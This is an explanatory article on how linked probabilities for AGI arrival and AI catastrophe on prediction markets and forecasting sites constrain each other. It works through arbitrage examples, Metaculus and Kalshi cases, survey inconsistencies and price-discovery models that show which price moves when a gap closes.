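# Arbitrage between linked AI forecasts, and which price or estimate moves

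## How linked forecasts constrain each other and how a trader profits from a violation

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a contract's price serves as a rough probability of the event. Several of these markets now list contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work). Forecasting websites collect probabilities for AGI and for the disasters that might follow it. These forecasts constrain one another. AGI cannot be more likely to arrive by 2030 than by 2035, and a catastrophe caused by AGI cannot be more likely than AGI itself.

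Published forecasts often break such rules. When the forecasts are prices, a trader can combine purchases and sales to make a profit whatever happens, which economists call arbitrage. The trader doesn't need an opinion about AI or to know which price is wrong. The trades also push the prices back toward agreement, but if three prices are jointly inconsistent, any of them could move. Which one moves matters to anyone who reads the price of an AI catastrophe as a measure of danger.

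### Contracts, order books and market makers

Each contract has a YES side, which pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO side, which pays $1 if it does not, so holding one of each guarantees $1. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, write this as a parity condition: the YES and NO prices must add up to 1. Selling YES at $0.20 is therefore equivalent to buying NO at $0.80. Prices track probabilities because traders buy or sell when the two differ. A trader who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to gain $0.10 on every YES bought at $0.60, and keeps buying until the price rises or the money runs out.

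Most of the large exchanges run an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Polymarket, one of the biggest, gives an example in its documentation in which the best offer to buy YES is $0.34 and the best offer to sell is $0.40. The site displays the midpoint, $0.37, as a 37% chance, but traders may not be able to trade at that price. A buyer who takes the best offer pays $0.40, and a seller gets $0.34. The six-cent difference is the spread. When the spread exceeds ten cents, the site shows the last traded price instead, and that trade may be old. A large order uses up the best offers and then fills at progressively worse prices. Depth is how much someone must trade to move the price by a given amount.

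Other markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed formula after each trade. The standard formula comes from the economist Robin Hanson, and Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out how it handles linked events. For a single YES/NO question the program keeps two running totals, q_yes and q_no, the numbers of YES and NO shares it has sold. It charges each trader the change in a cost function, b × ln(exp(q_yes/b) + exp(q_no/b)). The price of the next sliver of a YES share is the slope of that function:

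p = 1/(1 + exp(−(q_yes − q_no)/b))

When equal numbers of YES and NO shares have been sold, the YES price is 0.50, and each additional YES share sold raises it slightly. The constant b, which *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012) calls the liquidity parameter, determines how much trading it takes to move the price. With b = 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 takes about 41 YES shares, which cost about $22. With b = 1,000, the same move takes about 405 shares, which cost about $223.

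The program can lose money by providing this depth, because it trades with people who may have better information than its formula reflects. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum loss as b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, for a market that opens with no shares sold. For a YES/NO question, that is $69 when b is 100 and $693 when b is 1,000. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, within a broad class of market makers with the same maximum loss, none can be at least as deep as another at every price. Compared with one alternative from that class, Hanson's rule is deeper near 0.50 and shallower near 0 and 1, where prices for AI catastrophes tend to be.

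Many of the best-known AGI forecasts do not come from markets. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users for probabilities and publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for accuracy scores, medals and some cash prizes. The published number therefore moves only when people revise, add or withdraw forecasts. In an example from the site's guide, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community figure is 60%. If the first forecaster went to 99%, the figure would still be 60%, whereas one confident trader with enough cash can move a market price a long way.

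### The constraints

The simplest link between AI forecasts is the nested deadline. An event that happens before an earlier date has also happened before every later one, so the price for a later deadline must never be lower than the price for an earlier one. An undated listing on Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a trading page for contracts from the American exchange Kalshi, showed 64% for an announcement of AGI before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The contract's resolution rules, the written terms that decide how and when the exchange settles it, require a company to state officially and explicitly that it has reached AGI. "AGI-like" does not count. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives 7% for an announcement during 2029, 2% for 2030 and 27% for later or never. These figures are uneven, but they don't violate the rules of probability.

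The probability that an event happens by a later deadline can't be lower than the probability that it happens by an earlier one. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), a page on a site that tracks market odds, listed Kalshi's odds on March 28, 2026 as 51% for an announcement before April 2028 and 48% for one before July 2028. Taken literally, these odds imply a minus 3% chance of an announcement in the second quarter of 2028. A trader who could deal at those prices would buy YES on July for $0.48 and NO on April for $0.49, for a total of $0.97. If the announcement comes before April, the July YES pays $1. If it comes after June or never, the April NO pays $1. If it comes in between, both pay, so the trader makes at least three cents in every case. Traders may not have been able to deal at those prices, however, since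 a displayed percentage may be a midpoint or a stale trade, and three cents is less than many spreads.

Nested deadlines are a special case of implication. Whenever one event cannot happen without another, the first must not cost more than the second. Gebele and Matthes use the 2028 American presidential election as an example. J.D. Vance cannot win unless a Republican wins, so YES on a Republican plus NO on Vance must cost at least $1. A trader who buys the pair for less is guaranteed a profit. Gebele and Matthes describe the pair's payoff as a flat $1, but it is $2 if another Republican wins. The same rule applies to the AI pair from the opening paragraph, because a catastrophe caused by AGI cannot happen unless AGI arrives.

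A third constraint is that when exactly one outcome on a list must come true, the outcomes' prices have to add up to $1. Suppose a market asks which company will first announce AGI by 2031 and trades OpenAI at $0.35, Google at $0.20, Anthropic at $0.20 and "another company, or nobody" at $0.15. A trader can buy one YES on each for $0.90 and make $0.10, because exactly one of them pays $1. If the last price were $0.35 instead, the sum would be $1.10 and the trader would buy one NO on each. The four NOs cost $2.90 and three of them pay $1 each, so the profit is again $0.10. On Metaculus, according to its guide, the medians within a question group need not sum to 100% even when only one outcome can occur, because the site treats each as a separate question. This can happen even if each forecaster's probabilities sum to 100%. If three people assign three outcomes the probabilities (60%, 30%,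 10%), (10%, 60%, 30%) and (30%, 10%, 60%), the median for each outcome is 30%, and the medians sum to 90%.

The most important constraint for AI risk involves conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a catastrophe if AGI arrives. A conditional contract pays $1 if both events happen, pays nothing if only the condition happens, and refunds the purchase price if the condition fails. Metaculus has a scoring counterpart, the conditional pair, which asks for the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not. When the condition resolves, the site annuls the half that assumed the wrong outcome. Conditional forecasts have to satisfy the product rule, which says that the probability of both events equals the probability of the condition times the conditional probability. Together with the probability of the condition, the two halves of a pair also determine the unconditional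 forecast. If AGI by 2035 has a 50% chance, and high unemployment in 2036 has a 30% chance with AGI and a 4% chance without it, then high unemployment has a 17% chance overall, and any other published figure contradicts the first three.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) found arbitrage on Polymarket both within single markets, where the prices of exhaustive outcomes failed to sum to a dollar, and across logically linked markets. Gebele and Matthes searched more than 100,000 events on ten platforms for counterparts on other platforms. About 6% had one, and contracts on the same event differed in price by 2 to 4% on average, after allowing for trading costs. Because their data exclude sports but pool all other subjects, they are good evidence that linked contracts differ in price but weaker evidence of how much AI contracts do.

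### The betting argument

Philosophers usually justify these rules with an argument about bets. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to a remark by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. In this argument, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would willingly buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. If those prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices, called a Dutch book, guarantees a loss to one side.

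The proof works by constructing the bets. Say a person values a bet on "an American company reaches AGI first" at $0.30, a bet on "a Chinese company does" at $0.10, and a bet on "one or the other does" at $0.50. An opponent sells the person the combined bet for $0.50 and buys the two separate ones for $0.40 in total. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person is certain to lose $0.10. De Finetti called probabilities that allow a sure loss like this incoherent, and all others coherent. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955: prices that satisfy the axioms allow no such set of bets. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that people often omit the converse, although the argument is worthless without it, because obeying the axioms would be no protection if everyone were exposed to sure losses anyway.

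De Finetti extended the method to conditional probability with the refundable bet described above. If someone's prices break the product rule, a trader can make a Dutch book against them with three bets: one on both events happening, one against the condition, and the conditional bet.

Philosophers still argue about what this proves. A person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, and may never meet an opponent able to exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument exposes a defect in how such a person evaluates options, given idealised assumptions about how beliefs and bets connect, but does not show that incoherent beliefs are irrational in themselves. The objection about refusing to bet has much less force against market prices, because a price in an order book is an offer that anyone may take. An automated market maker is close to what the literature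 calls a forced betting situation, where one party must post odds and the other chooses the side and the stake. The objection does apply to Metaculus, where a forecaster's numbers may be incoherent but nobody can make money by betting against the site.

Two of the argument's assumptions cause problems on real exchanges. The first is that a person buys and sells at the same price, but on a real exchange there is a spread between the two prices. The second is that a dollar is worth the same in every outcome, which is clearly doubtful when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe.

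### A worked example

This example uses three contracts with invented prices. A pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and trades at $0.50. C pays $1 if that AGI causes a catastrophe by the same deadline and trades at $0.05. The conditional contract, C given A, trades at $0.20 and refunds its buyer if AGI has not arrived by then. Since the catastrophe cannot happen without the AGI, the product rule requires C to trade at 0.50 × 0.20 = $0.10, which is twice its current price.

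The trader buys one C for $0.05, sells one conditional contract for $0.20, and buys 0.20 of a NO share on A for $0.10, at $0.50 a share. These trades bring in $0.20 and cost $0.15, so the trader starts with $0.05. Three outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Cash at the start | From C | On the conditional contract | From NO on A | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2035 | +$0.05 | $0 | −$0.20 (refund) | +$0.20 | $0.05 |
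| AGI, no catastrophe | +$0.05 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |
| AGI and catastrophe | +$0.05 | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | $0 | $0.05 |

Each purchase covers one of the amounts the trader may owe after selling the conditional contract. If AGI never comes, the trader owes a refund of $0.20, which the fraction of a NO share pays. If the catastrophe comes, the trader owes $1, which C pays. If a, c and r are the prices of A, C and the conditional contract, the guaranteed profit per set is ra − c, the amount by which the prices miss the product rule. If C were too expensive instead of too cheap, the trader would reverse all three trades and earn c − ra.

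The spread can eliminate this profit. If each contract has the six-cent spread from Polymarket's example, centred on the prices above, the trader pays $0.08 for C, receives $0.17 for the conditional contract, and pays $0.53 a share for 0.17 of a NO share. The trade loses a hundredth of a cent. On a real exchange, prices can therefore deviate from the product rule by about five cents in this direction, at these prices, before anyone has a reason to trade. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of the example ignores spreads, fees and the wait until 2035.

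The same three numbers could also appear on Metaculus, where no trade would follow, even if every forecaster were coherent. Suppose three people answer all three questions. The first gives AGI by 2035 a 90% chance and catastrophe given AGI 5%, which makes the catastrophe 4.5% likely. The second says 50% and 20%, hence 10%. The third says 20% and 25%, hence 5%. The medians are 50% for AGI, 20% for catastrophe given AGI, and 5% for the catastrophe. Pointing out the violation would give none of the three a reason to change their forecasts.

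A trader can profit from the violation on a market, and the trades themselves move prices. Buying C raises its price, selling the conditional contract lowers that contract's price, and buying NO on A lowers the price of A. Each trade shrinks the gap, and the trader can repeat the set, at a smaller profit each time, until the gap closes. Infinitely many combinations of prices would close it. C could rise to $0.10 while the other two prices stay the same. The conditional price could fall to $0.10, since 0.50 × 0.10 is 0.05, or A could fall to $0.25, since 0.25 × 0.20 is also 0.05. All three prices could also move, for example to $0.40 for A, $0.175 for the conditional contract and $0.07 for C.

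The three cases mean different things to anyone who uses the prices as forecasts. In the first, the chance of catastrophe has doubled. In the second, the chance of catastrophe has not changed, but AGI looks half as dangerous as before. In the third, AGI is as dangerous as before but half as likely to arrive by 2035.

The trader makes the same five cents whichever of these is right, so the profit doesn't show which one is. If C was the mistaken price and the true probability of catastrophe is 10%, the C contract has an expected gain of five cents, and the other two trades break even on average. If the conditional price was the mistake and the true figure is 10%, the gain comes from selling that contract, because the seller takes in $0.20 and expects to pay back $0.15. If A was wrong and AGI has only a 25% chance, the gain comes from the NO shares, because the trader bought 0.20 of a share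 at 25 cents per share below their expected value.

Arbitrage therefore determines which way the trader pushes each price, but not how much of the correction comes from each one. That might depend on information, if people who know a great deal about one of the three questions are ready to trade its price back to where it was. It might depend on depth, if the trader's money moves the shallowest market furthest. Or it might depend on the design of the market, if a single program prices all three contracts from one joint distribution and the gap never opens.

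## Whether AI forecasts that seem to contradict each other really do

Arbitrage works only if the forecasts really conflict. Two forecasts can look inconsistent because they cover slightly different events or because different people made them on different days. They may also be medians, which don't add and subtract the way averages do. Several apparent contradictions among AI forecasts have such explanations, and a trader who mistook one for an arbitrage opportunity could have lost the whole stake.

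### The missing months on Metaculus

One much-discussed case involves three questions on Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for a date, using a fairly low bar for AGI. A companion question is about the date of "general AI" and has a higher bar. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, an undated forum post probably from early 2024, compared the three. Forecasters' median was April 2026 for weak AGI and January 2031 for general AI, about 57 months later. Their median for the time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI was 26 months.

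The differences between the definitions make the mismatch worse. A weak AGI has to pass a modest Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from under 100 hours of play. A general AI has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. It also has to average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

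The post's writer thought the third question used the same definition of strong AI, but its title asks about superintelligence. Metaculus has defined a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021 as well as the best humans in each field. Such a system could presumably assemble a model car too, so superintelligence should arrive no earlier than general AI, and the wait for it should be at least as long. The starting point might explain part of the mismatch. The writer could not tell which definition of weak AGI the third question used, and with a stricter one, the wait would be measured from a later date.

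A reply to the post gave a better explanation, that the difference between two median dates need not equal the median gap between the events. Suppose a forecaster thinks three cases equally likely. Weak AGI and general AI arrive in years 1 and 11 in the first case, years 2 and 3 in the second, and years 9 and 11 in the third. The median dates are year 2 and year 11, which are nine years apart. The gaps are ten years, one year and two years, so the median gap is only two years, yet the forecaster is coherent. With averages, the two figures do match, since the average dates are 4 and 8⅓ and the average gap is 4⅓ years.

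Medians alone therefore can't prove a contradiction here, since early arrivals might be followed by long gaps. Metaculus also publishes quartiles, which allow a stricter check. In late October 2025, its forecasters gave weak AGI a 75% chance of arriving by May 2031, and gave the gap a 75% chance of being 135 months or less. Each of these has a 25% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 50%, and the chance that both hold is at least 50%. If both hold, superintelligence arrives by August 2042. The median for general AI was June 2033, and it would have to be later than August 2042 to contradict those two forecasts.

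The figures fit together even better if the length of the gap doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives. Adding the two medians gives a date in mid-2030, but fitting a lognormal (a long-tailed curve) to each set of quartiles and adding the two distributions gives a median date for superintelligence in 2033. The extra three years come from the tails, because either a long wait for weak AGI or a long gap after it can make superintelligence late, while an early arrival requires both to be short. The result is rough, and many people would dispute that there will be almost no time between general AI and superintelligence, as it implies, but the view is coherent.

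Older figures are harder to reconcile. In another undated forum thread, *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?*, a reader noticed 11 years between the dates for weak and general AI, but only about ten months between AGI and superintelligence. Those figures would agree only if the gap had a very long tail. Someone replied that people had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice before and that it remained.

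Saved copies of the Metaculus pages show what happened to the three estimates afterwards. The November 2024 figures come from casens, the December 2024 and July 2025 figures from Metaculus, and the March 2026 figure from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

| Date of the figures | Weak AGI | General AI | Months between the dates | Median on the gap question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 |
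| November 2024 | October 2027 | – | – | 42.2 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | – | – | – | 29.9 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – | – |

All three forecasts moved, but they didn't converge. Between the original post and October 2025, the date for weak AGI moved 18 months later and the date for general AI 29 months later. The median gap ended seven months higher, after rising much further and falling back. The mismatch between the median gap and the gap between the two dates grew from 31 months to 35. Nobody could make money by closing this mismatch, and if the explanation from medians is right, the forecasts didn't contradict each other.

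The gap question also had fewer forecasters: 332 in October 2025, compared with at least 1,700 for each of the other two. People who replied to the original post suggested that forecasters on one question might not know about the others, or might forget to update their forecasts on them.

### Announcements of AGI on Kalshi

Kalshi's contracts on an AGI announcement avoid the problem of medians, because each price refers to a single event. In the inverted pair from March 2026, the later deadline had odds three points lower than the earlier one, but those odds came from an aggregator, not from Kalshi's order book. If they were midpoints, a three-cent spread on each contract would have removed the profit, because the trader pays half of each spread. Fees would have made the trade worse, and the trader's money could have been tied up for two years. The correctly ordered prices from Solflare come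 from a copy saved on June 8, 2026 and are for different deadlines, so they don't show when or how the March inversion closed.

Kalshi also has a narrower contract. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed, in an April 2026 copy, a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030. An announcement by OpenAI is also an announcement by a company, so this contract should not cost more than the general one, which covers any company. It did not, at least on figures two months apart. However, the general contract's rules exclude phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI", while the much shorter rules for the OpenAI contract require only that OpenAI announce it has attained AGI. A loosely worded statement from OpenAI could conceivably settle the OpenAI contract as YES without counting for the general one. A trader who had sold the OpenAI contract and bought the general one would then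 lose on the first without winning on the second.

Kalshi's prices are compatible with the Metaculus forecast, despite appearing inconsistent, because the two concern very different events. In June 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 71% chance that a company would announce AGI before 2030, while three months earlier the Metaculus median for general AI was September 2032. A company can settle the Kalshi contract by explicitly claiming to have achieved AGI, provided that at least two of the listed news outlets have covered its finances or corporate profile. Its system need not be able to assemble a model car, which Metaculus requires. A laboratory could also build a system that meets every Metaculus criterion without calling it AGI. Neither event implies the other, so the rules of probability don't determine which should be more likely.

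### Contracts on the best AI model

Kalshi and Polymarket both run monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model. Both use rankings from Arena, a website that asks users which of two answers they prefer. But Kalshi's terms name a specific model, while Polymarket's contract names a company and covers any eligible model from that company.

The remaining rules differ too. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), an article from a site that tracks these markets, compared the terms for December 2026. Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon. If models tie on rank, both exchanges look at Arena's score. If the scores also tie, Kalshi picks the model with more votes and then the one released earlier, while Polymarket uses the alphabetical order of company names.

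In late November, three Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon, held top positions on the leaderboard, and Polymarket prices implied about a 97% chance that Google would win the month. Suppose YES on Carbon costs $0.85 on Kalshi and NO on Google costs $0.03 on Polymarket. The pair costs $0.88 and pays $1 if Carbon or another company's model wins, but it pays nothing if Argon or Neon wins. A trader who treats the two contracts as the same event would wrongly expect the pair to always pay $1.

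| Leader at 10 a.m. and at noon | YES on Carbon (Kalshi) | NO on Google (Polymarket) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon at both | $1 | $0 | $0.12 |
| Another company's model at both | $0 | $1 | $0.12 |
| Another Google model at both | $0 | $0 | −$0.88 |
| Carbon, then another company's model | $1 | $1 | $1.12 |
| Another company's model, then a Google model | $0 | $0 | −$0.88 |

These prices don't violate any rule of probability. Carbon cannot be first without Google being first, so Carbon should be the cheaper contract. The trader has bet that no other Google model will win, and loses on both positions if Neon or Argon overtakes Carbon.

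This kind of loss was possible in October 2026. According to DeFi Rate, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models that Kalshi had listed came first, so every Kalshi contract for the month settled as NO. A trader holding YES on any of those models and NO on Google would have lost both. Every Kalshi contract also settled as NO in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket. In the other 12 of the 15 months that DeFi Rate lists, including all of the first 11, through June 2026, the winning model on Kalshi belonged to the winning company on Polymarket.

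Buying one YES on every listed model for less than $1 in total is a safe arbitrage only if one of those models must win. Kalshi's list had no contract for an unlisted winner, and in July, September and October that buyer would have lost everything. The trading app Accrue's contract *Best AI model on May 8?* counts any unlisted model as "Other", so one outcome always wins.

If Carbon cost more than Google, buying YES on Google and NO on Carbon would be close to a true arbitrage. The trader would still lose both positions if Carbon led at 10 a.m. and an Anthropic model overtook it before noon. A tie could also make both positions lose. If Carbon and an Anthropic model had equal ranks and scores but Carbon had more votes, Kalshi would pay out on Carbon, while Polymarket would break the tie alphabetically and put Anthropic ahead of Google. Such a tie is very unlikely because Polymarket compares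 unrounded scores, but a trader who earns one or two cents per pair can afford few losses.

Contracts with almost the same title can differ too. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* ranks models by score, whereas the contract for May 8 ranks them by position and uses the score to break ties. Both use the leaderboard without "style control", an adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers that can change the order of the models. Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?* uses the leaderboard with it. In Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* (2025), a tie for first place is enough for YES, so more than one company can win and the prices may add up to more than $1 without creating an arbitrage.

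### Machines that can do every task but not every job

Forecasts in a survey can seem to contradict each other even when everyone answers at about the same time. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey's dates are now mostly of historical interest, but it is still a good example of how much a question's wording can matter.

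One question was about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents to both were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

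Medians can't explain this result, because Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If each respondent thinks that full automation of occupations is at least as likely as full automation of tasks by every date, the same must be true of the averaged curves. Differences between the groups of respondents aren't a convincing explanation either, since the survey assigned questions at random and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

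The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, they forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long employers would take to replace everyone. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these explains the gap.

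A cleaner experiment in the same survey asked about the same event in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines doing all tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Since the definition was the same and the assignment random, the way of asking produced the difference. It is hard to know which answer, if either, is closer to what the respondents believe, and many may not have had a settled view before the survey.

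Forecasts of catastrophe have the same problem. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Such answers contradict each other only if they violate a logical relation between the questions. Extinction within a century cannot be more likely than extinction at any time, and extinction through loss of control over AI cannot be more likely than extinction through AI from any cause. If similar groups of people give the narrower question a higher probability, their combined answers are inconsistent. Otherwise the two figures are compatible, and anyone who quotes one as the probability of AI catastrophe should say which question was asked.

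### Matching contracts across exchanges

Gebele and Matthes had to match contracts with different wordings to find events listed on more than one exchange. Their data come from real-money platforms and run through August 2025. Checking every pair of events would have meant around ten billion comparisons, so they first kept only pairs from different platforms, in the same subject category and with overlapping dates. For each contract, software then picked the 20 others whose descriptions were closest in meaning. A language model read the rules for each candidate pair and judged whether the two contracts would pay out in exactly the same circumstances, or whether one implied the other. Human checks on samples of 1,000 pairs suggested that fewer than 2% of the accepted matches were wrong.

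The 6% of events with a counterpart elsewhere include both equivalent events and events linked by implication. About 8% of Polymarket's markets and 2% of Kalshi's have a strict equivalent. The typical prediction market lasts just over a day, but the linked ones usually run for several weeks, so duplication is most common among the prominent, long-running questions that people are likely to quote as forecasts.

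Gebele and Matthes had usable price data from seven of the ten platforms and looked at the 1,000 links with the most trading. The typical gap of 2 to 4% remained even in the most actively traded links. For some pairs of equivalent contracts, a profitable trade existed almost the whole time both were open. For the rest, there was almost never one, because costs such as platform fees used up the difference.

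Gebele and Matthes conclude that these gaps come from obstacles to trading, such as having to hold both positions until the event settles, and not from disagreement about the event. That is plausible for many pairs, but it depends on the contracts being equivalent. Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts on the highest temperature in New York were not, because Kalshi's used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket's used the one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. The language model and the human checker both missed this.

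Gebele and Matthes also compared the stated rules of the matched contracts and, where they could, how the contracts actually settled. New York's weather was the only exception they found. This is good evidence against large errors but weak evidence against small ones, because two contracts that settle differently in one case out of 50 will nearly always settle the same way. If that one case always favours the same contract, the fair prices differ by two cents, about the size of the gaps they measured. Differences in rules could therefore explain some of the apparent mispricing.

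This matters more for AI contracts than for the mostly political contracts in their data. Exchanges rarely disagree about who won an election, but they could easily disagree about whether a company has achieved AGI or whether AI caused a catastrophe.

### Telling a real violation from an apparent one

For contracts, the safest test is to list every way they could settle, including ties, unlisted winners and contracts that check the result at different times. If the trader's combined positions would pay out less than they cost in any of these cases, the trade is a bet against that case, and the apparent profit may only be fair payment for the risk. If no such case exists, the trader still needs offers in every order book at the same moment, at prices that leave a profit after trading costs.

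For surveys and forecasting sites, the equivalent test is whether one person with coherent beliefs could have given all the published figures. Quartiles are more useful than medians here, as the Metaculus example shows, and averages are better still when the same people answered every question. If no coherent set of beliefs fits the figures, the mismatch may still come from different crowds, dates or instructions. Asking the same people all the questions together can settle this. If their average answers still conflict, the inconsistency is real.

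By these standards, Kalshi's inverted deadlines in March 2026 are the clearest violation among the AI cases, because the two contracts differed only in their deadline. However, there is no evidence that anyone could have traded at the displayed odds.

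## The view that the better-informed price holds and the others follow

In the worked example, AGI by 2035 traded at $0.50, a catastrophe caused by it at $0.05, and the conditional contract at $0.20. On one view, which of these prices moves depends on what other traders know. Suppose people who follow AI closely trade the AGI contract and are confident that $0.50 is right. When the arbitrageur's purchases of NO push the price down to $0.48, these traders buy YES until it is back at $0.50. If nobody with similar knowledge trades the catastrophe contract, the arbitrageur's purchases of YES raise its price and nobody pushes it back down. An observer who sees the catastrophe price double while the other two hold can infer that the catastrophe price was out of date.

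With three linked prices, one has to make the whole correction only if informed traders defend the other two. If they defend only the AGI price, either of the others could still move. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a simpler case, where several exchanges list the same contract and there is only one gap to close.

### Why informed traders might gather in one market

Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, model a trader with private information who thinks an event has probability s. An exchange quotes a price P, and each contract costs the trader c in fees and other friction and moves the price by k. The most profitable order is (s − P − c)/k contracts, with an expected profit of (s − P − c)²/(2k).

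Suppose a trader puts the probability at 70%, the price is 60 cents and the friction is two cents. On a deep exchange, where 100 contracts move the price by one cent, the best order is 800 contracts and the expected profit is $32. On a shallower one, where 100 contracts move it by four cents, the best order is 200 contracts and the expected profit is $8. Either order pushes the price to 68 cents. Other informed traders make the same calculation, so they tend to choose the deeper exchange too, unless fees or the law keep them out.

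The price of YES rises first on the exchange where the informed traders buy it. YES still trades at 60 cents on the other exchange, so an arbitrageur buys YES there and NO on the first exchange. If the first price falls, the informed traders buy YES again. Nobody has a reason to keep the second price at 60 cents, so it rises to close nearly all of the gap.

### The error-correction model

Economists measure this with an error-correction model. They assume that the gap between two prices for the same thing tends to close, and they estimate how much each price contributes to closing it. At each step, each price moves toward the other by its own coefficient times the current gap. Suppose the first exchange's price is 60 cents, with a coefficient of 0.05, and the second's is 50 cents, with a coefficient of 0.20. The first price falls by half a cent and the second rises by two cents. That leaves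 a gap of 7.5 cents, so the next moves are a quarter smaller.

| Step | First price (cents) | Second price (cents) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 52.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 59.1 | 53.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 0.6 |
| Eventually | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0 |

The second price moves eight of the ten cents, so the first exchange's component share is 80%. This measure, which Gonzalo and Granger introduced in 1995, is the other exchange's coefficient divided by the sum of the two, or 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20). If the first exchange's coefficient were zero, its share would be 100% and its price would never respond to the second price.

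Real prices also receive new shocks constantly, so researchers regress each price change on the previous gap and on recent changes, and treat whatever the regression can't predict as a surprise. In the example, a surprise rise of one cent on the first exchange eventually raises both prices by 0.8 cents. The same surprise on the second exchange eventually raises both by only 0.2 cents, because most of it fades. *Price Discovery in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2025) calls the lasting part the efficient price and treats deviations from it as transitory.

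The component share ignores the size of each exchange's surprises. Hasbrouck's information share, also from 1995, accounts for size by measuring the fraction of the variance of lasting price changes that comes from surprises on a given exchange. If surprises on the two exchanges are independent and equally large, the first exchange's information share is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If the second exchange's surprises are typically four times as large, each exchange has an information share of 50%, although the first one's component share is still 80%. When both prices tend to jump in the same interval, the variance cannot be divided uniquely between the exchanges. Researchers assign the shared part to one exchange, then to the other, and report the range and its midpoint.

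The model suits equality constraints, such as the product rule, better than nested deadlines. AGI by 2030 can trade at any price below AGI by 2035, so there is no particular gap to close unless the order reverses, as it did in Kalshi's displayed odds in March 2026.

### Nine betting venues in the 2024 election

Aktuğ and Torul applied these measures to nine venues that took bets on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 American presidential election. On three of them, Polymarket, Kalshi and the British exchange Betfair, customers traded with each other. The other six were bookmakers, which set their own odds. The data are probabilities at five-minute intervals from January to November, except for Kalshi, whose data start on October 4.

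The venues' probabilities for the same result differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Some of that is the bookmakers' profit margin, which Aktuğ and Torul did not remove when they converted odds to probabilities.

The main estimates, which leave out Kalshi and two bookmakers, give Polymarket an information share of 47.5% and Betfair 37.1%, or nearly 85% together. No bookmaker has more than 11%. But these figures are midpoints, and all six add up to 108%, so the two markets' part of the total is closer to 78%. By component share, Betfair is slightly ahead of Polymarket, at 41% to 37%.

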